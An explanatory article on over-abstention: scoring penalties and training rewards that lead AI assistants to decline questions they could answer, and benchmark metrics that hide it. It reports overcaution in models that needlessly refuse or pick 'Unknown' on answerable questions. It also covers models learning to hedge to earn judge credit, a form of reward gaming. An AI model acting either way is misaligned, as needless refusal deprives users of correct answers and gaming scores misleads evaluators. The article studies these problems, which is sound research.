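# Over-abstention: when penalties for wrong answers make AI assistants decline questions they could answer

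## What is over-abstention, and how can a scoring rule cause it?

An AI assistant over-abstains when it replies "I don't know" to a question that it would answer correctly often enough to make an answer worthwhile. Suppose a user asks two assistants what year a small-town railway station opened. The first would name the right year only about one time in ten, but it names a year anyway, as confidently as it would state the boiling point of water. The second would be right eight times in ten, but it replies that it doesn't know.

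Most research on false answers has concerned assistants that guess. Developers call these assistants' confident falsehoods hallucinations. A popular remedy is to change the scoring so that a wrong answer loses points but "I don't know" does not. This weakens the incentive to guess, but it also makes abstention (any reply that declines because the model does not know or is not sure) the safe choice. If the penalty is large enough, or if training goes wrong, the assistant can end up declining questions it could answer.

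### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A language model first learns to predict text, then goes through further training, called post-training, that turns it into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many errors to the first stage. Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text. The paper argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before post-training.

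Post-training could teach the model to admit such gaps, but the usual tests discourage it. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else scores "I don't know" the same as an error. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, points out, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply on such a test, because whatever the model believes about the answer, some guess has a positive chance of being right. They also examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit, which could be lower than the score for an answer containing false statements.

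Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the effect. According to OpenAI, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

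Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors, scoring "I don't know" as zero, and telling the model the scoring rule. Their sample instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and sets the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 when it is 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula), and 9 when it is 90%. School examiners adopted such penalties long ago. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams deduct marks for errors or used to, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

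Unlike older tests with penalties, which mostly applied the penalty at marking without stating it, the proposal puts the penalty in the prompt. It would also change the mainstream benchmarks rather than add another specialised test. According to the paper, developers have no agreed way to weigh accuracy against errors when the penalty is hidden. If the prompt states it, a single model could be the best at every setting by guessing when the instructions favour a guess and abstaining otherwise. The paper's term for this is behavioural calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala adds that the target can change with the context.

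### The answering threshold

How sure must a model be before an answer pays? Let p be the probability that its answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points (the error penalty), and an abstention earns r points (the abstention reward, zero in the proposal above). An answer earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

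An abstention earns r for certain. Answering therefore scores better on average when

(1 + λ)p − λ > r.

Add λ to both sides and divide by 1 + λ:

p > (λ + r)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. When r = 0, it becomes λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input. The table gives the threshold under five scoring rules and applies each to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

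| Error penalty λ | Abstention reward r | Answering threshold | Expected score of an answer at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 = 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 0 | 9/10 = 90% | −3.0 | abstain |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3/2 = 65% | 0.2, against 0.3 for abstaining | abstain |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05/1 = 5% | 0.6, against 0.05 for abstaining | answer |

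With a 60% chance of being right, answering is the better choice under two of these rules and abstaining is better under three. The fourth row has the same penalty as the first, but a bonus of 0.3 for "I don't know" raises the threshold from 50% to 65%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a training reward of this form, with 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value for "I don't know". The last row has no penalty, and its small reward for "I don't know" makes abstaining the better choice only when a guess is very unlikely to be right, as with the stranger's birthday.

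Penalizing wrong answers and rewarding abstention can create the same incentives for a test-taker that maximizes its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. A penalty of λ with no credit for abstaining is equivalent to no penalty and a credit of λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining, because adding λ to every score and dividing by 1 + λ converts the first scale into the second. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

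All this describes an ideal test-taker. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) derive the threshold for r = 0 but warn that it guarantees nothing about a real model. The model's estimate of its chance of being right may be wrong, and even when the estimate is accurate, the model may not follow the rule.

### Three reasons for the same "I don't know"

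Nobody can tell from a count of abstentions whether something has gone wrong, because three quite different situations produce the same reply.

A model that abstains often may be responding correctly to the scoring rule. Under a penalty of 1, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average by answering, so it should decline. Many of the abstentions by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini seem to be of this sort. When Kalai and colleagues ran the model on SimpleQA for their *Nature* paper, it abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. They then told it to make its best guess every time. Abstentions fell to 1.5% and correct answers rose to 21.8%, while errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The extra attempts, about 62 per hundred questions, produced only about six more correct answers, or roughly one in ten. Some of the original abstentions on these questions may have been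 needless, but as a group they scored better than guessing under any penalty of 1 or more.

A model may also abstain when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. In the railway station example, the assistant has an 80% chance of being right, so under a penalty of 1 it gives up an average of 0.6 points each time it declines. This can happen because a model underrates its own answers or applies a stricter threshold than the one it was given. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a mild case of the second cause in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. The study fitted a decision rule to the model's behaviour under a range of instructed thresholds and found it moderately conservative. An increase of one percentage point in the model's confidence offset an increase of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

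A model can also abstain without weighing its chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions with a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the threshold. Moon explains that to obey a threshold, a model needs a way to decline and a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with the threshold. A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model has such an estimate or makes the comparison.

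In the remaining situation, the model follows the rule, but the rule is wrong for the user. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident, so it declines a question it has an 80% chance of getting right. A user who asked about the load limit of a lift may be grateful, but most people who asked what an acronym stands for would rather have had the answer. Kalai and colleagues use these examples to argue that how serious an error is depends on context, and they concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Somebody else therefore has to pick the penalty, with little information to base it on. They note that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any threshold strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies that ranking, because if a correct answer scores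 1 and a wrong one scores 0, no answer can score anything in between.

A strict scoring rule can make even a well-calibrated model withhold many correct answers. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even such a model may have to abstain prohibitively often to become highly reliable. In an extreme case, a model reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Under a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it should decline every question, and users lose seven correct answers for every ten questions they ask.

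Whether a model would be right "often enough to justify answering" thus depends on whose threshold is used. A model that abstains even when its chance of being right is above the rule's threshold needs better training or a better estimate of that chance. If the model is following a rule that is too strict, the penalty needs to be lowered, and teaching the model to follow the rule more exactly would not help the user. Each fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk, as He and colleagues observe, so changing that attitude generally means retraining the model or choosing another.

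### What "answerable" can mean

To call an abstention needless is to claim that the question was answerable, and researchers use that word in at least three senses.

A question is answerable in the loosest sense if an answer exists. "How long will the drive take?" has no answer until the user names a destination. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on questions that lack needed information in this way, with a reward of 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if the model also identifies what is missing. In a narrower sense, a question is answerable if the evidence at hand supports an answer. Suppose a user pastes the first three pages of a lease and asks for the notice period, which is on page nine. The answer exists, but the model cannot find it in the pages it has. In the narrowest sense, a question is answerable if the particular model would get it right. A small model may misread a lease that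 contains the clause, and a large one may correctly give a scientist's birthday from memory. OpenAI lists similar obstacles when it explains why accuracy on hard questions stays below 100%: unavailable information, ambiguities that need clarification, and the limited abilities of small models.

The threshold formula uses only the narrowest sense, because p is the chance that this model answers this question correctly. A tester who instead labels every question with an entry in the answer key as answerable will count it as a fault when a model declines to give an obscure birthday, even if the model would have got it wrong.

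### From a scoring rule to a training reward

An exam candidate reads the marking scheme and decides when to guess, but a model in training learns from the scores without making that calculation. Developers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which each of the model's responses receives a reward and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make well-rewarded responses more likely. When answers are checkable, a program can do the marking, for example by comparing a response with a reference answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study this kind of training, including a version that rewards "I don't know" on school mathematics problems. A reward with separate values for correct, wrong and abstaining responses is called a ternary reward.

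Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and rates each against the others. Suppose the penalty is 1 and a group of eight contains four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above average, an abstention 0.25 below and a wrong answer 1.25 below. Standard GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread, which here is about 0.83. Bottman and Oblomkov, and He and colleagues, omit this division. The update makes correct answers more likely, and wrong answers and abstentions less likely. With two correct answers and four wrong ones, the average would be −0.25, so abstentions would be above average and the update would make them more likely too. The update starts to favour abstention when the share of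 attempted answers that are right falls below half, which is the answering threshold for a penalty of 1.

On a single question with a mixed group, GRPO pushes in the direction that the formula prescribes. But if all eight responses earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is harmless if all eight are correct, but if all eight are abstentions, the model gets no signal that answering would have earned a higher reward. The model also uses the same parameters for every question, so a push towards "I don't know" on hard questions can carry over to easy ones. This is one way training can make a model abstain more than the threshold calls for.

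Developers commonly add a restraint called the KL anchor, which subtracts from the reward a small multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the model at the start of training. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Che and colleagues put the usual multiple between 0.001 and 0.05. In their experiments, models trained with an error penalty and a KL anchor stopped answering questions they could still solve within ten training steps, even though the anchor might be expected to pull a model that starts out answering nearly everything back towards answering when it declines too much.

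## How is needless declining measured, and which scores hide it?

To find over-abstention, a tester needs to know whether the model answered each question and whether its chance of being right was high enough to justify answering. This gives four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented model that faces 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and has a better than even chance of being right on 60 of them.

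| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable (60 questions) | 45: 42 right, 3 wrong | 15: over-abstention |
| Not answerable (40 questions) | 10: all wrong | 30: appropriate abstention |

A tester who only marks the replies against an answer key counts 42 right answers, 13 wrong answers and 45 abstentions. The 15 needless abstentions are among the 45, but these totals don't separate them from the other 30. Several widely used scores are calculated from these totals alone.

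### What the basic measures count

The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. It measures needless declining directly, but the tester must know which questions are answerable. Counting every question in the answer key as answerable would give 45 out of 100, or 45%. The rate also doesn't penalize guessing, so a model that answers everything gets a perfect 0%.

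Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts, here 55%. It measures how often the model declines but not which questions it declines. A model that declined 45 of the 60 answerable questions and guessed at the other 40 would have the same coverage.

Precision on attempted questions is the share of attempts that are right, here 42 out of 55, or 76%. It tends to rise as a model declines more of the questions it is less sure about. A model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would have a precision of 100%.

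The next table compares the invented model with two extreme policies on the same 100 questions. It assumes that the model would have got 14 of its 15 needlessly declined questions right.

| Measure | Invented model | Never answers | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-abstention rate | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Coverage | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision on attempted questions | 76% | undefined | 56% |
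| Net score at λ = 1 | 29 | 0 | 12 |

### Asking again with abstention ruled out

In a forced-answer test, the tester asks the model the declined questions again and tells it to answer, which supplies some of the missing information. The invented model would get 14 of its 45 declined questions right, or 31%. Under a penalty of 1, that average makes the abstentions look justified, because the 30 hopeless questions outweigh the 15 worth answering. The test that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5-mini has the same limit, since it justifies the model's abstentions only as a group.

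Judging each question separately takes many samples, since a single forced answer may be right by luck. Che and colleagues drew 256 forced answers per question to test whether models that had mostly stopped answering had lost the knowledge or were declining questions they could still answer. They counted a question as solvable only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on the model's accuracy was above the answering threshold. In each of three training runs, at least 432 of 500 held-out questions met this standard at every check. Forced answers were right 94% to 97% of the time, while the median probability that the model would choose to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less.

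The same study shows that an option to abstain can make a model answer fewer answerable questions even before training with penalties. A 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 answered 91% of its answerable questions without the option and 51% with it.

Forcing models to answer also has weaknesses. The instruction to answer changes the prompt, and Moon's experiments showed that wording alone can strongly affect behaviour. On a four-option test, blind guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Some models still decline, as GPT-5-mini occasionally did.

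### A silent model in fourth place

A net score is easy to compute because it requires no forced answers and no judgement about which questions are answerable. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A model that gets 45% right and 55% wrong scores −10, and a model that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 0. The model that always declines ranks ten points higher, although its users get no correct answers and the other model's users get 45 per hundred questions.

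This happened, at least on paper, when the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in business, law, health and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, instructed each model to answer only if it was confident and scored it by

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would therefore have come fourth. They consider this rare in practice, since the two models that abstained most still attempted 42% and 65% of the questions.

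That leaves 33 models at or below zero. Che and colleagues report "at least 33 of more than 36", but they took the figure from the launch paper, so it describes the models of late 2025. The top scores have since risen well above zero, the score for declining every question. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, the top three are 54, 48 and 46. This edition drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so an easier test cannot explain the rise.

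Among lower-ranked models, declining most questions can still improve the score. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of −1 for MiniCPM5-1B, a small open model that declined the vast majority of the questions. That was the best result in its size class, where other models scored between −70 and −89. A model with a billion parameters probably doesn't know most of these answers, so declining may have been right nearly every time, but a model that declined out of habit would have got the same score.

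In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a larger version, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, for a score of −12. It must therefore have answered about 20% incorrectly. Declining every question would have raised its score by 12 points but left its users with no correct answers.

The choice of penalty also affects the top of the table. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the October edition with a score of 54, although Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 46, has the highest accuracy. The published rates imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 68 right and 22 wrong. A penalty below roughly 0.54 would reverse their order. Neither score shows whether Gemini 4 Carbon could have answered nine more questions correctly.

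### When more correct answers make the hallucination rate worse

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It is meant to show how often a model answers wrongly when it should have said it didn't know. A model that always abstains has a rate of 0%, the best possible.

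The rate also has a less obvious flaw, which is that it can rise when a model stops abstaining needlessly. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If it answered those 10 questions correctly instead, it would make no new errors, but its rate would rise to 30 out of 30, or 100%, because the denominator includes abstentions but not correct answers.

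This affects a widely quoted ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Before the change in behaviour, the model in the example would earn 6 points for accuracy and 1.25 for its hallucination rate, a total of 7.25. Afterwards it would earn 7 and 0, so its total would fall by a quarter of a point even though it gave ten more correct answers.

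The same weighting can rank a model that declines every question above one that answers them all. The first earns the full 5 points for its hallucination rate and none for accuracy. The second, if it gets 45% right, earns 4.5 points for accuracy and none for its hallucination rate.

### RA-F1 and its moving threshold

Another approach combines two measures that fail in opposite directions. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) score search agents, models that look things up before they answer, with RA-F1 (reliability-aware F1). This is the harmonic mean of precision on attempted questions and accuracy over all questions. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so a model cannot make up for very low accuracy with perfect precision.

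RA-F1 contains no explicit penalty, but it does imply an answering threshold. Let c be the number of correct answers, n the number of attempts and N the number of questions. Precision is c/n and accuracy is c/N, so their harmonic mean is

F = 2 / (n/c + N/c) = 2c / (n + N).

Suppose the model attempts one more question, with probability p of being right. On average, the numerator grows by 2p and the denominator by 1. The new score is higher than the old one when

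2(c + p) / (n + N + 1) > 2c / (n + N),

which simplifies to 2p > F, or

p > F/2.

Answering thus raises the score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A weak model with an RA-F1 of 0.2 gains by answering when its chance of being right is above 10%. At 0.6 the threshold is 30%, and it reaches 50% only for a perfect model. These thresholds correspond to error penalties (λ) of about 0.11, 0.43 and 1. RA-F1 is therefore never stricter than a net score with a penalty of 1, but its strictness varies with a model's score and is lowest for the weakest models.

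The invented model from the start of this section has an RA-F1 of 84/155, or 0.54. If it answered every question, its RA-F1 would rise to 112/200, or 0.56, even though its errors would rise from 13 to 44. Its net score, with a penalty of 1 per error, would fall by 17 points.

RA-F1 does give a low score to an agent that declines almost every question. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one agent got 49.3% of questions right and declined 1.7%. Another, trained with a small credit for declining, declined 99.9% and got almost none right. Their RA-F1 scores were 0.496 and 0. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, their net scores (percent right minus percent wrong) would have been 0.3 and −0.1, almost a tie.

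But RA-F1 can hide smaller differences in behaviour. The next table shows three agents that Zhang and colleagues taught to search and then trained with different fixed credits for declining. The wrong-answer shares and net scores are calculated from the published figures.

| Credit for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | RA-F1 | Net score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.556 | 11.6 |
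| 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 0.561 | 27.6 |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 0.550 | 29.7 |

RA-F1 hardly changes from top to bottom, while the share of declined questions rises from 1% to 42%. Per hundred questions, the agent with a credit of 0.6 declined about 41 more than the agent that received no credit and gave about 11 fewer correct answers. If the two agents otherwise knew the same things, the answers given up had been right about 28% of the time. That is half the RA-F1 score of 0.556, and under the RA-F1 formula, giving up answers with that accuracy leaves the score unchanged. Declining those questions was worthwhile under a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, but a user who loses nothing by a wrong answer would only have missed out on the correct ones.

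### Why testers pair the questions

None of these scores distinguishes a model that recognises unanswerable questions from one that merely declines a lot. To tell them apart, the test must contain both answerable and unanswerable questions. Otherwise a model can get full marks by always abstaining, if every question is unanswerable, or by never abstaining, if every question is answerable.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets in which at least some of the questions should be declined. For part of the mathematics and science material, it pairs each existing problem with a copy that omits everything before the final question. For example, if a problem gives the price of apples and then asks for the total cost, the copy only asks for the total cost. A good model should solve the original and decline the copy.

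Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measure abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that declines every question has a recall of 100%, so they also compute abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. They found precision generally high and concentrated on recall. But precision depends on the mix of questions. On a test with 80 unanswerable and 20 answerable questions, a model that declines everything would have a precision of 80%, and the harmonic mean of its precision and recall would be 0.89, even though its false-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions it declines, would be 100%.

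Scoring the questions in pairs removes this dependence on the mix. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that carry out tasks with software tools. It has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should decline. The two versions differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. In one example, a user asks the agent to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version the agent should decline, the document's file details give 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

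An agent earns credit for a pair only if it carries out the version it should and declines the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that decides at random, acting with probability q, gets both versions right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. Because the two versions are nearly identical, an agent also can't succeed by learning that certain topics or styles of request usually call for a refusal.

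Paired accuracy can still hide whether an agent declines too often or too rarely. Suppose one agent passes 90% of the tasks it should carry out and 50% of those it should decline, while a second passes 50% and 90%. They could both pass 45% of the pairs, although only the second declines too much. Liu and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on each half separately. In addition, they measure how often an agent correctly declines one task in a pair when it has carried out the other, so that an agent that can't use the tools doesn't get credit for caution.

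Pairing shows that a question has an answer, or that a task is feasible, but not that the model being tested would get it right. To find that out, a tester would also need to force the model to answer.

### What counts as an abstention

Scoring also requires deciding which replies are abstentions, and when there are thousands of replies, another language model usually does this. If a user asks when a bridge opened and the assistant replies, "Probably 1874, but I'd check that," the three benchmarks would not all treat the reply the same way.

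Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from directly answering as an abstention, including expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers. Their judge might therefore count the bridge reply as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues use the "not attempted" label only when the model gives no answer, so their judge should mark the reply as right or wrong according to the date. Liu and colleagues require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. An agent that voices doubts but still takes the action, or that silently stops halfway, has not abstained under their rules. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, they also check the record of the agent's actions rather than rely on its closing message.

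The definition of abstention can change a false-abstention rate severalfold. Suppose that on 100 answerable questions, a model gives 60 correct answers without a caveat, 20 correct answers with one, 15 wrong answers and 5 refusals. If only refusals count as abstentions, its false-abstention rate is 5%. If the judge also counts every answer with a caveat, the rate is 25%, although the user received the right answer in 20 of those 25 cases. On unanswerable questions, the broader definition makes the same model look better, because a guess with a caveat can be counted as an appropriate abstention.

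Judges also make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as their judge and found that its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. If it mislabelled 12% of answers and 12% of abstentions, a model that truly abstained on 5 of 100 answerable questions would appear to abstain on about 16, made up of 4.4 genuine abstentions and 11.4 mislabelled answers. The two error rates are unlikely to be equal in practice, but when genuine abstentions are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can mislabel enough answers to account for most of the apparent abstentions.

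The definition matters even more when developers use the judge's verdicts as training rewards, because a model can then learn to hedge in whatever way earns credit. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can mark, because a judge that sometimes gives credit for hedged text weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly. The distortion can grow as the judge gives such credit more often.

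## Do current assistants decline too much or too little?

Researchers have found that assistants sometimes decline too much and sometimes too little. In some tests, models answered nearly every question even when told that an error would lose them a hundred points. In others, including "Unknown" among the possible answers led models to decline questions they could often get right. Much of the best-known evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since replaced, so these results are partly out of date.

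### Stated penalties that changed little

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether models decline more often when the prompt states the penalty for an error. They ran 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 1,273 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Every prompt allowed "I don't know" as a reply. In four versions of the prompt, they also told the model to maximise its expected reward and gave the scoring rule, which was 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error, depending on the version. A fifth version left the rule out.

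The answering threshold under these four penalties rises from 50% to 83%, 96% and 99%, so a model that followed the rule would decline more questions as the penalty grew. Instead, the models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. On MedQA, no model declined any question under any of the five prompts, across about 70,000 replies.

A model that answers every question outscores one that declines them all as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than its ratio of right to wrong answers. Error rates on MedQA ran from 6% to 36%, so the most accurate model would break even at a penalty of about 16 and the least accurate at about 1.8. With a penalty of 1, then, answering every question was a sensible policy for all of them, even if it wasn't the best possible one. With a penalty of 100, even the most accurate model would score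 about −506 per hundred questions.

The models declined somewhat more often under a stated penalty on GPQA, where they got only 24% to 74% of the questions right. GPT-4o declined 4.91% of the questions without a stated penalty and 20.76% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.56% to 10.94%. These increases were too small. No model got more than 74% right, so a model that obeyed a 99% threshold would have declined at least a quarter of the questions.

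Mohamadi and colleagues take their results to suggest that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer, but the GPQA figures make that look too strong. One of their examples is also weaker than it seems. On a GSM8K problem about two people's salaries, DeepSeek-V3 called the wording ambiguous, wrote "I don't know" as the safest reply under a penalty of 5, and then answered $99,076.92. This was marked wrong. But one person earned $40,000, which was 30% more than the other, and if both salaries then rose by 40%, the total is $99,076.92. Such disputes matter at a threshold of 99%, because a model that is sure of its arithmetic still can't be 99% sure that its answer matches the answer key.

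### Reasoning models and missing information

Every MedQA question has a right answer, but Kirichenko and colleagues looked at questions that have none or that leave out information the model needs. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at the prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

The main result of AbstentionBench is that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work out a problem in writing before it answers, improved accuracy but reduced abstention on questions that called for it by 24% on average. The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects on which the training had concentrated. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the question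 and then gave a definite answer.

Longer reasoning didn't fix this. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. The written reasoning often contained doubts missing from the final answer, as with DeepSeek-V3's abandoned "I don't know". Size didn't help either. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

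The team also traced the change through Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of post-training. Abstention generally improved in the earlier stages, though it worsened on questions that lacked needed context. Abstention then declined in the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is consistent with a right-or-wrong reward teaching a model to guess, but it doesn't prove the cause.

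The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models that are now old, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Performance also depended heavily on the kind of question. Some models were almost perfect on questions whose answers nobody knows and close to zero on medical cases with missing details. On this benchmark, models mostly erred by answering when they should have abstained, since they were usually right when they did abstain.

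### Declining more than half the questions

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found the other extreme in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. It declined 56.77% of the questions in a task made up of short factual questions generated from Wikipedia pages. The researchers assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, so an ideal model should answer every question. The table compares Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct with a smaller Meta model from the same year, using shares of wrong answers and net scores calculated from the published rates.

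| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong when it answered | Net score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 26.8% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.8% | 40.1% | 20.0% | 50.2% | −0.3 |

The smaller model attempted about 37 more questions per hundred than the larger model, but got only 8 more right and 29 more wrong. The larger model was far more reliable when it answered. If a right answer earns one point, the larger model scores higher under any penalty above about 0.3 points per wrong answer.

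The 56.77% figure is not a false-abstention rate, because a model can train on a page without retaining every fact on it. If the larger model knows at least as much as the smaller one, it would have correctly answered at least 8 of the 57 questions it declined, or about one in seven. The real share could be much higher, but with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, declining these questions was a mistake overall only if that share exceeds one half. Measuring it would require a test that forces the model to answer them.

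### "Unknown" as a third choice

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. The current version of their 2025 paper covers newer, lightweight models, namely DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They gave each model 1,000 logic questions from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each question gives some statements and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true or false. Half of the conclusions were true and half false.

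With only two answer options, the models got 79% right on average. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", they chose it for 34.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation. When they removed the "Unknown" option from the questions on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right, while random guessing would get 50%.

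Whether the abstentions were mistakes depends on the penalty. At 66% accuracy, the average score for answering one of these questions is

0.66 − 0.34λ.

With a penalty of 1, answering earns 0.32 points more than abstaining, so the models lost points by choosing "Unknown". With a penalty of 2, answering earns −0.02, almost the same as abstaining. With a penalty of 3, it earns −0.36, so abstaining is clearly better. The break-even penalty is 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9. A rougher estimate from the overall results is about 1.35, because adding the "Unknown" option reduced right answers by about 19.8 per hundred questions and wrong answers by about 14.7.

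Many abstentions can be needless even when a model's average accuracy on the questions it declined is 66%. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of those questions and has a 50% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 66% when k is 32%. If the model could tell the two groups apart, it should answer the 32% whatever the penalty and decline the rest when the penalty is above 1. So even at a penalty of 2, where answering all the declined questions would score about the same as declining them all, as many as a third of the abstentions might be mistakes.

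Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had abstained. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models answered that the question was objectively unanswerable, rather than that they were unable to answer it. The researchers see this as a failure of self-knowledge, since the models often answered the same questions correctly when they weren't given the option to abstain.

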